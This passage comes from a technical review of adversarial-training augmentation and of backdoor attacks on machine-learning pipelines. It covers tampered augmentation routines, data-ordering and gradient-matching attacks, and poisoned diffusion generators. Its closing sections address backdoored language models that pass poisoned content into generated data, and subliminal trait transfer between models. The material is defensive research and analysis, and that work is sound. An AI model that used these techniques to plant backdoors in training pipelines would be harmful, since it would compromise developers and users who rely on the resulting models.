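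IDBH can also eliminate the late decline when the training method changes too. In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023), networks trained with IDBH and the paper's recipe reached their highest robustness in the final epoch, with or without weight averaging.

### Generated images and the current record

Transforms produce images close to the ones they start from. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a preprint by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, measured this by finding the most similar image to each augmented one in a large comparison set. The closest match was a training image for 84% of CutMix images and a test image for only 4%. For images from a diffusion model trained only on the training images, the shares were 22% and 20%, so the generated images were about as likely to resemble unseen photographs as training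 ones.

The team then trained networks on a million of these images and the 50,000 originals, using weight averaging and early stopping in every case. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent. The larger network has 267 million parameters.

| Added images | Smaller network | Smaller, with CutMix | Larger network | Larger, with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44 | 57.50 | 57.17 | 60.07 |
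| 1 million generated | 60.73 | 60.73 | 63.58 | 64.20 |
| 500,000 real, pseudo-labelled | 63.05 | 62.06 | 65.88 | 66.56 |

The 64.20% result used no outside data, but it depended on the million generated images as well as augmentation and weight averaging. CutMix and weight averaging reached 60.07% without those images. The 64.20% is sometimes attributed to augmentation and weight averaging alone.

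On the smaller network, CutMix did not help when combined with generated images and did slight harm with extra real ones, probably because the network had no capacity left for harder images. Only the diffusion model's images prevented robust overfitting. Images from two older types of generator improved robust accuracy by only 1.1 and 1.6 points.

Gowal and colleagues developed the work on generated data into a separate paper, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Later teams used better diffusion models and many more images. Their scores appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* reports an early version of the leaderboard, from late 2020. The best robust accuracy was then 65.87% with extra data and 57.14% without. An ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy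 had 0.00% robust accuracy.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang and others, raised the record to 70.69% in 2023, and *Auto-ART* (2026) still used that figure as its example of the state of the art. The network trained on 50 million synthetic images and had a clean accuracy of 93.25%, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. By June 2026 the network had dropped to fifth place. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks an even larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Their 2024 paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reports a robust accuracy of about 74%.

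Progress at the top of the leaderboard has since slowed. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from RobustBench for the 8/255 bound was published after 2024. Recent work has looked for gains at a fixed size. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal representations during training, which raised a 28-layer wide ResNet's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86% and its clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%.

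These results require a lot of computation, since adversarial training already takes roughly ten times as much as ordinary training. Rebuffi and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours on 32 of Google's TPU cores to train the smaller network with no added images. Fifty million images are a thousand times the CIFAR-10 training set, so a single pass through them takes as much computation as 1,000 ordinary epochs, not counting the computation needed to generate them. Fifty million images are also far too many for anyone to check by eye for tampering.

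More computation may not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbed images no longer show their original class. If so, a perturbation bound of 8/255 does not always preserve an image's label, and part of the remaining error is a fault in the benchmark.

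### Why the studies disagreed

Li and Spratling's results for cutout, without weight averaging, support three different conclusions depending on which networks are compared. Cutout is 5.3 points better than crops and flips at the end of training and 1.0 point better when each is at its best epoch, but its final network is 0.5 points worse than the best network trained with crops and flips. Rice and colleagues came to prefer early stopping by making this last kind of comparison. A developer who plans to use early stopping should compare the best epochs, chosen on separate validation images.

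Weight averaging explains less of the disagreement than Rebuffi and colleagues' results suggest. In Li and Spratling's experiments, it raised the best accuracy of every augmentation in the table by 0.4 to 1.0 points, but accuracy with crops and flips was still only 42.93% at the end of training. With CutMix, their averaged network lost 3.1 points late in training, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues' kept improving. Li and Spratling used a smaller network and PGD training instead of TRADES, and either difference could be responsible.

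The amount of data had a larger effect than the choice of transforms. IDBH and weight averaging together improved on early stopping by about three points on Li and Spratling's ResNet. A million generated images added more than six points on Rebuffi and colleagues' smaller network, which already had weight averaging and early stopping.

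## Backdoors planted by augmentation code

Many developers import augmentation code from an open-source library without reading it. Someone who publishes a tampered copy can therefore change the training examples of everyone who installs it.

### What the attacker controls

Rance and colleagues study an attacker who controls only the augmentation routine. The stored dataset, the network, the loss function and the rest of the training program are clean. The routine receives training examples and returns altered ones, but it has no access to the classifier. Poisoned examples exist only in the batches that the routine returns, and with streaming augmentation they are discarded after one training step.

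The attacker is still in a strong position because, in the most common design, the augmentation routine wraps the whole dataset, so it handles each image together with its label and can store information between calls. Ordinary software tests may also miss the tampering. According to *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024), even widely used machine-learning repositories often rely on basic tests, such as checking that an output has the right shape. A routine that tilts a picture of a frog and relabels it "airplane" would pass that check.

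*CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in models of tabular data, distinguishes between poisoning the data, the code and the model. The code category covers several different attacks, which leave evidence in different places:

| What the attacker changes | Where the evidence is, apart from the trained model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Stored dataset | The stored images and labels |
| Augmentation routine | The routine's code, and the batches while they exist |
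| Order of the examples | The sampling code, and any log of which example came when |
| Loss function | The training code |
| Finished weights | The weights themselves, which differ from those that training produced |

Retraining on the stored data removes edited weights, but it removes a backdoor planted by augmentation code only if the developer also replaces that code.

Some classifications of backdoor attacks have no natural category for tampered augmentation. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) groups attacks into dataset poisoning, changes to model parameters, and injection while the model is in use. Tampered augmentation is closest to dataset poisoning, although the dataset on disk never changes.

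Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, distinguish attackers who can alter the dataset from stronger ones who can alter the training process, and say that much of the literature on defences deals only with the first. An attacker who controls the augmentation routine falls between the two. The routine changes only data, but it leaves the stored dataset untouched, so a defence that scans that dataset will find nothing.

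Retraining the model with a trusted copy of the routine and comparing the weights isn't a simple test either. Jia and colleagues point out that random augmentation makes even untampered training runs differ.

The attacker in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) has far more control, running the whole training process and choosing augmentations separately for clean and triggered images. Augmentation helps the backdoor, but this attacker could have planted it without augmentation.

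### A rotation as the trigger

The simplest attack by Rance and colleagues works like the white-square attack described earlier, with an ordinary image transform in place of the square. For a random share p of the examples, the routine applies a transform T and changes the label to the target class c, which is "airplane" on CIFAR-10. It returns the other examples unchanged. The training program then unknowingly minimises

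$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-p)\,\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + p\,\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,c\big)\Big]$$

The first term trains the network normally, and the second trains it to respond to the backdoor. The two barely conflict if transformed images look different from ordinary ones. A network has plenty of capacity to label an upright frog as a frog and a frog tilted by 45 degrees as an airplane.

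The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent. The first row is an untampered classifier.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.43 | 10.08 | 78.13 | 2.33 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 94.66 | 100.00 | 77.45 | 100.00 |
| Gaussian blur | 94.37 | 100.00 | 77.45 | 100.00 |
| Inverted colours | 94.05 | 98.96 | 77.54 | 95.91 |
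| Vertical flip | 92.46 | 98.73 | 74.97 | 91.94 |
| CutMix with an image of the target class | 94.43 | 99.34 | 77.44 | 99.33 |
| CutMix with an image of another class | 94.56 | 99.48 | 77.49 | 99.23 |

With the rotation trigger, the backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier scored 0.23 points higher on clean images than the untampered one. That difference is about the standard error of a single score near 94% on 10,000 images, so it doesn't suggest that the attack improved accuracy. Checking accuracy on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor.

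The vertical flip reduced accuracy more than the other triggers did, probably because some pictures, such as a frog photographed from above, look much the same upside down. The routine sometimes labels such a picture as a frog and sometimes flips it and labels it as an airplane. The classifier can't reliably assign different labels to images that look alike, which is also why it couldn't separate upright 6s from rotated 9s.

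A high attack success rate shows that the network learned the trigger, but not that the backdoor would stay hidden. If a classifier labelled blurred pictures as airplanes, its users would soon notice, since out-of-focus photographs are common. Images tilted by 45 degrees are rarer in most uses, so a backdoor triggered by that rotation would usually be harder to notice.

This attack has to change labels, which is its clearest trace. A rotation or a blur should leave every label unchanged, so a developer can check for the attack by comparing the labels before and after the routine runs. The altered labels also appear in any saved batch, and the instruction that alters them is in the source code.

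CutMix hides the change better because the genuine method also alters labels. A cat picture partly covered by an airplane should get a mixed label, but the tampered version labels it only as an airplane. Someone skimming the labels expects to see them change, and Rance and colleagues accept that manual checks work less well here. A stricter check would still expose the tampering, because the two original labels and the pasted area determine the correct label.

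CutMix was a weaker trigger on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It succeeded on 81% to 84% of triggered images, while the rotation succeeded on 99.97%.

Ordinary transforms can also serve as triggers for other kinds of data. *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning* (Wang et al., 2025) uses graph augmentation operations as triggers and tests the attack on four standard datasets. The attacker poisons training samples instead of tampering with the augmentation code.

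### Attacks that only change the order

An attacker can also influence training without altering any image or label. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates attacks that control which examples the training program receives and when. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method of updating a network from small random batches. The tampered code could be in the sampling software, the storage system or the operating system.

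The order of training examples matters because each update starts from where the previous one ended. Suppose a model's only parameter starts at 4. One example pulls it towards 0, another pulls it towards 8, and each update moves it halfway. If the example pulling towards 0 comes first, the parameter goes to 2 and then to 5. In the opposite order, it goes to 6 and then to 3.

For two updates with learning rate η, the general formula is approximately

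$$\theta_{\text{end}} = \theta_{\text{start}} - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the first and second examples' losses at the starting point, and H₂ is the second derivative of the second example's loss. Only the last term depends on the order. In the example, η is 0.5, H₂ is 1 and the gradients are 4 and −4. They cancel in the middle term, and the last term is +1 or −1 depending on the order, so the result is 5 or 3.

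Random shuffling makes these last terms point in varying directions, so they tend to cancel over a long run. An attacker who controls the shuffling can prevent that. Computing the terms directly takes a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues sort the data by loss instead. When the attacker can't see the victim's network, they train a second network, called a surrogate, on the same data and use it to estimate the losses.

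When the attacker rearranged whole batches, the best test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.51% to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker regrouped the images into new batches, it fell to between 26% and 31%. The network reached that accuracy in the first epoch, while the attacker was still observing the data, and its accuracy then dropped to roughly that of random guessing. In another test, tampering with only the tenth epoch set the network back for more than 90 epochs.

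Anyone would notice a classifier that guesses at random. The backdoor version of the attack is less conspicuous, and it relies on the fact that an update depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Very different images can have the same average. If a batch of triggered and relabelled images would give a gradient of (3, −1), two clean images with gradients of (5, 0) and (1, −2) produce the same update. The attacker therefore looks for clean images that satisfy

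$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{loss}(\text{clean batch}) \approx \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{loss}(\text{poisoned batch})$$

and supplies those. The network learns to respond to the trigger without ever training on an image that contains it.

How well this works depends heavily on the trigger and on what the attacker knows. Shumailov and colleagues tested it on a VGG16, an older image network, with these best attack success rates:

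| Training data | Flag-like pattern | Nine white lines |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, attacker can see the network | 91.03 | 33.93 |
| Clean images, attacker has only a surrogate | 68.07 | 17.55 |

An untampered network scored about 10%, and openly poisoning the data gave more than 99%. The results with the flag-like pattern varied a lot between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 points for the 91.03% result and 19 points for the 68.07% result. In the 91.03% case, clean accuracy was 78.46%, about one point below normal.

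Shumailov and colleagues found that the attacker mainly controls which mistakes the network makes on inputs far from its training data. The attack therefore seems better at changing the network's wrong answers than at overriding its correct ones.

Inspecting the images and labels one by one does not expose these attacks, because all of them are genuine. A log of which images the program used can expose the backdoor version, which may repeat some images and never use others. The attacks that only rearrange the data can use every image exactly once per epoch, so they pass that check. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from.

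In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, using the same examples equally often but in different orders. Two orders that stayed the same in every epoch led to 99.5% test accuracy, while ordinary reshuffling led to 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. Another order, designed to be harmful, prevented learning altogether.

LeDoux attributes the effect to the same kind of order-dependent term, which here adds up instead of cancelling, and warns that no audit of individual examples could detect it. The effect was shown on a single artificial task with a highly regular structure, and it may be much weaker on photographs.

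Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, found a much smaller effect on MNIST. They ordered the training examples to try to make units of the network output zero and stop learning, an attack that reduces accuracy but doesn't plant a backdoor. Placing 100 chosen examples ahead of the other 59,900 lowered test accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Each figure comes from one run, and ordering 50 examples did less harm than ordering 20, so some of the difference may be chance.

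### Clean images that imitate a poisoned batch

Rance and colleagues moved the gradient-matching idea from the sampling code into AugMix, which normally blends transformed versions of an image using random weights. Their tampered version chooses weights that make a batch of clean images yield nearly the same gradient as a poisoned batch. Each augmented image is one that genuine AugMix could have produced, and each label is correct.

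AugMix gives the attacker finer control than reordering does. An attacker who only selects images has to take the closest match among the batches tried. AugMix's blending weights vary continuously, so the routine can adjust them with gradient descent.

In the test, a ResNet-50 was trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and then on ten tampered batches. Its attack success rate was 95.77%, compared with 10.62% for an untampered network, and its clean accuracy was 79.10%, compared with 83.83%. Both clean scores are low for CIFAR-10 because training was short. The experiment does not show how much of the backdoor would survive if normal training continued afterwards.

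The AugMix attack's result is less than five points above the ordering attack's best figure of 91.03%, but the ordering attacker could see the victim's network in that case. The AugMix attacker had only a surrogate, though with the favourable assumption that it shared the victim's architecture. The lead is about 28 points over the ordering attack with a surrogate of a different architecture. The victims also differed (ResNet-50 and VGG16), so neither comparison isolates the benefit of using AugMix.

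For the attack to work, the augmentation routine has to store information between calls, train a surrogate classifier, and search for new weights before returning a batch. Rance and colleagues report that the search takes a noticeable amount of time. The attack is also visible in the source code, because AugMix does not normally need a second classifier or gradients.

The 4.7-point drop in clean accuracy is a weaker clue, because a developer who has never trained this network with a trustworthy copy of AugMix doesn't know the score should have been higher.

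The augmented images look normal, but their blending weights are no longer random. A developer who records the random numbers meant for each batch could recompute the batch with a trusted copy of AugMix, and a tampered batch would not match the result. This check puts into practice what Shumailov and colleagues demand, which is randomness with a known origin.

### A different warp for each class

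*Flareon* (2022) presents an attack that doesn't change the labels and requires no knowledge of the victim's network. Its triggers are slight warps, which shift parts of an image by small distances in a pattern specific to each class. During training, the tampered routine applies the frog warp to pictures of frogs, the truck warp to pictures of trucks, and so on. A person looking at a warped picture of a frog still sees a frog with the correct label.

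After training, the attacker applies the truck warp to a picture of a frog, and the classifier labels it "truck". The attacker can choose any class as the target each time, whereas the rotation attack above always produces the label "airplane".

*Flareon* attributes the classifier's use of the warp to shortcut learning, the tendency of a network to pick up whatever feature lowers the loss most easily. Although the frog is already in the picture and the classifier may not need the warp, the warp is easier to learn because it is the same in every frog image, while the frogs vary in colour, pose and background.

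The attack depends on the other augmentation in the training program. An ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributed, gave these CIFAR-10 results in per cent:

| Ordinary augmentation | Clean accuracy, untampered | Clean accuracy, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 96.14 | 95.35 | 94.12 |
| Removed | 92.26 | 78.23 | 65.91 |

Random crops and similar transforms make training images harder to recognise and almost impossible to memorise, so learning the warp helps the classifier reduce its loss. Suppose that, without relying on the warp, the classifier can give an augmented image of a frog only a 70% probability of being a frog. The loss on that image is 0.36, and learning the warp could remove most of it. Without augmentation, the same image appears in every epoch, so the classifier can memorise it and raise the probability to 99%. The loss is then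 0.01, and learning the warp could barely reduce it. In *Flareon*'s terms, details of the individual training images are then stronger shortcuts than the trigger.

That explains the lower attack success rate better than the lower clean accuracy. An untampered network without augmentation can also memorise its training images, yet it scored 92.26%, 14 points more than the attacked one, so memorisation alone can't explain the loss. The attacked network probably still relied to some extent on the warps instead of features it needed for unwarped test images, but the ablation doesn't establish this.

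Ordinary augmentation thus made the backdoor more reliable and also masked its effect on clean accuracy, which fell by only 0.8 points. Removing the ordinary augmentation lowered the untampered network's accuracy by 3.9 points but the attacked network's by 17.1. Such a large fall could be a warning sign that gives a developer reason to examine the remaining code. However, this is a single comparison on one dataset, and other networks may depend on augmentation for reasons unrelated to an attack.

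Comparing labels before and after the routine doesn't expose this attack, because the routine doesn't change them. The images, however, differ from those a genuine copy of the library would return for the same random numbers. The code also has to look up an image's label to select the warp, whereas a normal warp, crop or flip never uses the label.

All the attacks on augmentation code described here use labels. The rotation attack replaces them, the AugMix attack needs them to compute gradients, and the warp attack uses them to select a pattern. A developer could therefore pass the routine only the images and reattach the labels afterwards. This would block the attacks as published without affecting transforms that don't need labels, but it wouldn't work for mixup or CutMix, which do. Even for the other transforms, the defence is incomplete, because code running inside the training program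 can often reach data that wasn't passed to it.

### Larger models and newer attacks

These experiments used small images. Rance and colleagues worked with pictures up to 32 pixels wide, and *Flareon* added CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The rotation attack relies on a simple association that large networks should also be able to learn, so there is little reason to expect it to fail at scale. It is harder to judge whether the gradient-matching attacks would scale. Shumailov and colleagues argue that larger datasets help the attacker by offering more clean images to choose from, but also say that finding an exact match becomes intractable as datasets and batches grow. Training a surrogate alongside a very large model would also use enough computation for someone to notice.

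Some newer attacks tamper with software beneath the augmentation library. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a trojan in the runtime middleware, the layer that carries out a network's calculations. The trojan can interfere with training in ways that would be impractical with poisoned data alone, and reading the augmentation code would not reveal it.

Generative augmentation can also introduce backdoors. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) uses a compromised diffusion model to pass a backdoor to classifiers trained on images it generates, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) inserts triggers into the internal representation from which Stable Diffusion produces an image. Rance and colleagues had already hidden a backdoor in the weights of an older type of image generator, where inspecting the source code can't reveal it.

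## Backdoors carried by generated training data

An attacker who tampers with an image generator's weights can poison the images it produces even if the developer's scripts, real photographs and labels are all clean.

### From generator to classifier

The attacker trains an image generator on a dataset of ten classes, where the pictures of one class, say "airplane", carry a faint pattern. The generator learns the pattern as part of what airplanes look like, and the attacker publishes the generator. A developer then prompts it with ordinary class names and trains a classifier on real and generated images together. Among the generated images, only the airplanes carry the pattern, and every label is correct.

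A training set of 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 generated ones has 5,000 real airplanes without the pattern and 5,000 generated airplanes with it. The pattern is in 5% of the training images, all of them airplanes, so it predicts the class perfectly. But half the airplanes lack it, so the classifier still has to learn what airplanes look like, which keeps its clean accuracy high.

The attacker later adds the pattern to a photograph of a frog. The photograph now contains evidence for both "frog" and "airplane", a conflict that never arose in training, and the attack succeeds only if the pattern influences the classifier more than the frog does. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's photographs or classifier, but the developer must use the generator to make airplane images.

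Other backdoors in generators affect only the generator's own output. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, poisoned ControlNets, which are add-ons that let a user steer a diffusion model with a second image, such as a map of edges. When that control image contained a small logo, the model produced an explicit picture. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked on 74% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the model and dataset. A developer who made training images from ordinary edge maps would never activate the backdoor, so a classifier trained on those images would not inherit it. A backdoor can reach the classifier this way only if the trigger appears in the generator's output when the input is ordinary.

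### An early attack on handwritten digits

Rance and colleagues tampered with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Their generator, DAGAN, takes a real image and some random numbers and returns a new image of the same class. They retrained it so that, for a chosen share of the 1s it received, it would return a 0 with a trigger pattern. The training program keeps the label of the original image, so the classifier learns to call a 0 with the trigger a "1". (The paper's formula gives the opposite direction, with 1s classified as 0s, but its description of the generated images gives this one.)

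The table shows the results in per cent on MNIST and on a 50-class subset of Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

| Share of affected class given the trigger | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, attack success | Omniglot, clean accuracy | Omniglot, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.25 | 0.00 | 84.14 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 75.91 | 38.60 | 53.10 | 73.33 |
| 50% | 83.30 | 99.65 | 29.66 | 53.33 |
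| 75% | 60.33 | 85.12 | 26.21 | 100.00 |

In the best MNIST case, the attack worked on nearly every triggered digit, but clean accuracy fell by 16 points. A digit classifier that gets one image in six wrong would attract attention. The Omniglot success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they may come from very few test images.

Rance and colleagues suggest that the task was too hard for this generator. DAGAN normally copies the features of the image it receives, whereas the attack requires it to recognise a 1 and then draw a 0 from scratch. The quality of DAGAN's images even without tampering may also have contributed to the result. The 99.25% baseline matches the figure in the paper's MNIST experiments without a GAN, so the baseline apparently doesn't include an untampered DAGAN.

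The paper calls this a clean-label attack, but a person who looked at the generated images would see 0s labelled "1". Later attacks on diffusion models avoid this mismatch, since the images generated for the airplane class do show airplanes.

### Diffusion models as carriers

*Data-Chain Backdoor* tested the full chain on CIFAR-10. It trained a diffusion model from scratch on images in which either all or half of the target class carried a trigger, then trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on equal numbers of real and generated images. For comparison, it also put the same triggers directly into real training images at the same overall rate, without a generator.

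The table covers four triggers from earlier work. SIG adds regular stripes. LC combines a trigger with changes that make the images harder to recognise, so that the classifier relies more on the trigger. Narcissus and COMBAT use finer patterns, optimised using a surrogate classifier. All figures are percentages, and the clean accuracies are for classifiers trained with the fully poisoned generator.

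| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success, all poisoned: direct → via generator | Attack success, half poisoned: direct → via generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 94.20 | 96.80 → 99.61 | 91.43 → 76.30 |
| LC | 94.39 | 67.27 → 72.19 | 36.18 → 14.13 |
| Narcissus | 94.15 | 98.79 → 63.29 | 97.88 → 58.61 |
| COMBAT | 94.30 | 97.72 → 75.03 | 93.28 → 63.51 |

A classifier trained without generated images had a clean accuracy of 93.8%, and one trained with images from an untampered generator had 94.53%. A developer who used the generator with the SIG backdoor would see accuracy rise by 0.4 points and might reasonably conclude that the augmentation was working. The untampered generator's accuracy was 0.33 points higher still, but that difference is about the size of the random error in comparing two such scores on 10,000 test images.

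The tampering didn't show up in Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure of a generator's quality, either. FID measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones, and lower is better. The untampered generator scored 9.03, and the tampered ones scored between 8.99 and 9.47. The tampering left nine of the ten classes unaffected, and images in the tenth still looked right.

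When the SIG attack poisoned half of the target class instead of all of it, its success rate fell by 23 points if the trigger came through the generator, but by only 5 if the trigger was in real images. Having fewer triggered examples therefore explains little of the 23-point drop, and the generator must also have reproduced the trigger less faithfully.

### Why diffusion models blur some triggers

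A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. A faint, irregular pattern looks much like noise, and *Data-Chain Backdoor* argues that the model tends to remove it too. Broad stripes are easier to tell apart from noise, so they remain in the generated images.

Because the training loss is a squared error, the model is also less likely to reproduce patterns that differ between images. Suppose a trigger makes a certain pixel brighter by 10 in half of the airplane images and darker by 10 in the others, and the noise hides which kind of image the model is looking at. If the model always predicts +10, its squared error is 0 half the time and 400 the other half, or 200 on average. If it always predicts 0, meaning no pattern, its squared error is always 100, which is the lowest average it can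 achieve.

Averaging can also explain the effect of half-poisoning. If half the airplanes have the pixel raised by 10 and the other half don't, the best prediction when the model can't tell which kind it is denoising is +5, a fainter version of the trigger. A perfect diffusion model would still produce one kind of image or the other as the noise cleared, and both in the right proportions, but real models only approximate this. Averaging can't explain why Narcissus did badly, since it uses one pattern for every image, so the fineness of the pattern must matter too.

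Stable Diffusion and similar models lose more detail because they compress the image, generate in the compressed form, and expand the result. A trigger that brightens and darkens alternate pixels by 10 averages zero over any small block, so a compressed version that mostly records each block's overall appearance will lose it. A stripe wider than the block leaves a trace. Compression can't explain the losses on CIFAR-10, where the generator worked directly on pixels, but it may contribute to those on larger images.

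On ten ImageNet classes, the SIG attack's success rate fell from 75.6% with direct poisoning to 66.8% with poisoning through a generator of the compressed kind. The rate for a modified COMBAT trigger fell from 74.5% to 51.6%.

Training such a generator from scratch takes a lot of computation, so an attacker is more likely to fine-tune an existing one. In the simplest version of this attack, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images with the COMBAT trigger, but only 2.5% of attacks on the resulting classifier succeeded. The model had already been trained on a huge number of ordinary images and did not readily learn the trigger. The pattern also leaked into other classes, and a pattern that appears in every class doesn't help a classifier distinguish between them. The leak also damaged the images, which had an FID of 79.21, compared with 23.07 for the untampered equivalent.

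The team raised the success rate to 46.5% by changing both the trigger and the training procedure, and SIG reached 63.7%. These tests used slightly stronger triggers than the ones in training. Fine-tuned generators do pose a real threat, but on this evidence the attack is much less reliable than the 99.61% on CIFAR-10 suggests.

Developers with few real images have the most to gain from a generator, but they have little real data to check it against. In one test with five real and 800 generated images per class, images from a tampered generator raised the classifier's accuracy on clean images by more than ten percentage points but also passed on the backdoor.

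### Changing the generator's internal representation

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* also deals with small datasets, several with only 100 real images per class. Its attack, InvLBA, changes the compressed representation of an image partway through generation, without altering Stable Diffusion's weights. The remaining steps turn that change into slight differences in the finished picture.

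An InvLBA attacker has more access than the publisher of a tampered model, because the method fits its trigger to the developer's own images, using a surrogate classifier, and interferes with the generator while it runs. This fits a dishonest augmentation service or library better than a downloaded set of weights. A developer who runs the library locally could find the extra step in its code, but a service that returns only finished images gives the developer no code to inspect.

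The paper's team first tried adding existing triggers to the pixels of generated images. These attacks mostly did worse than on real images. To explain why, they measured how confidently an untampered classifier f still recognises the target class c once the trigger is present:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_{x \text{ in class } c}\big[f_c(x + P(x))\big]$$

Here P(x) is the change that the trigger makes to image x. As with the class-specific warps in *Flareon*, a classifier is less likely to learn the trigger when it can already recognise the image. On ten ImageNet classes, the average confidence was 0.33 for real images and 0.45 for generated ones, and InvLBA lowered the average for generated images to 0.38.

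The measure doesn't fully account for the attacks' loss of success. On a dataset of pet photographs, it rose only from 0.29 for real images to 0.30 for generated ones, but the two strongest pixel-level attacks each lost about two thirds or more of their success.

The next table compares the attack success rates, in per cent, of InvLBA and the best of six older attacks on each dataset when applied to generated images.

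| Dataset | Best older attack | InvLBA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset | 12.51 | 98.27 |
| ImageNet subset, 10 classes | 14.89 | 72.44 |
| CelebA subset | 75.20 | 97.56 |
| Caltech-101 | 5.54 | 53.15 |
| Cars | 4.64 | 39.91 |
| Pets | 11.15 | 69.12 |

InvLBA's success rate averaged 71.74%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The attack was weakest on Cars, which has 196 classes. It poisoned 20% of the target class's training images, which is 2% of the whole training set with ten classes of equal size but about 0.1% with 196. Success also depended on how well the attacker had guessed the classifier's design, and ranged from 50.00% to 98.19% when the attacker's surrogate model had a different architecture.

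COMBAT did far worse here than in the *Data-Chain Backdoor* experiments, where it reached 75.03% on CIFAR-10 through the generator. On the small CIFAR-10 subset, it reached only 10.77% even with real images, so the generator can't be the main reason it failed. There were also far fewer images here, a smaller share of the target class carried the trigger, and the team had adjusted every older attack to be invisible. Given these differences, the two results don't really conflict, and a ranking of attacks from one paper may not hold in the other's setting.

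To test whether people could see InvLBA's trigger, the team showed 20 participants groups of five images, one of them poisoned, after telling them what backdoor triggers typically look like. Averaged over three datasets, the participants failed to pick out the poisoned image 80.22% of the time, no better than random guessing, which fails 80% of the time. The study did not test whether someone could find the trigger by comparing hundreds of images of one class with the output of a trusted generator, which would be a fairer test of what a careful developer could detect.

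### Poisoned text from language models

The image results apply only partly to text. A poisoned image generator puts the trigger into its output whenever someone asks for the target class. Most backdoors in language models activate only when the prompt contains a trigger, like the logo in the ControlNet attack. A developer who uses such a model to write training examples supplies the prompts, which probably don't contain the trigger.

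Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured how much poisoned content a backdoored model passes into the data it generates. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data that was 2% poisoned, then had it answer ordinary questions. When triggered, the backdoors worked more than 84% of the time in most cases. Yet across five standard backdoor attacks and three attack goals, at most 0.45% of the generated answers contained poisoned content, and usually far less.

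Their explanation is that ordinary questions rarely touch the poisoned subject. In the datasets they examined, between 0.00% and 0.24% of questions did. Even if the model gave a poisoned answer to every relevant question, at most 0.24% of the generated data would be poisoned. Poisoning the first model more heavily can't raise that limit, because the developer chooses the questions.

An attacker can get around this by teaching the model to include the poisoned content in answers to unrelated questions. When Liang and colleagues tested such an attack with the same backdoors, the poisoned share of the generated data rose to between 22% and 79%. They report that models trained on this data were about as vulnerable as the original model. But the attack is also much easier to notice, because anyone who reads a sample of the answers can see content that appears in a fifth or more of them. By contrast,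 participants in the InvLBA study couldn't find the trigger even when they knew that one image in five had it.

A closer match to the image attacks would be a language model that rewrites sentences for a sentiment classifier and inserts a particular phrase into the positive ones. The experiments above don't cover that case, but the mechanism should be similar, since the phrase would predict the label just as the stripes predict "airplane". Blurring would be less of a problem because a model either writes a word or doesn't, but the model might still use the phrase too rarely for the classifier to learn it.

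### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All the attacks so far leave a pattern or a piece of text in the generated examples that a sufficiently good inspection could find. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, instructed a language model (the teacher) to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model (the student) on the numbers alone, and it too began to name owls as its favourite animal.

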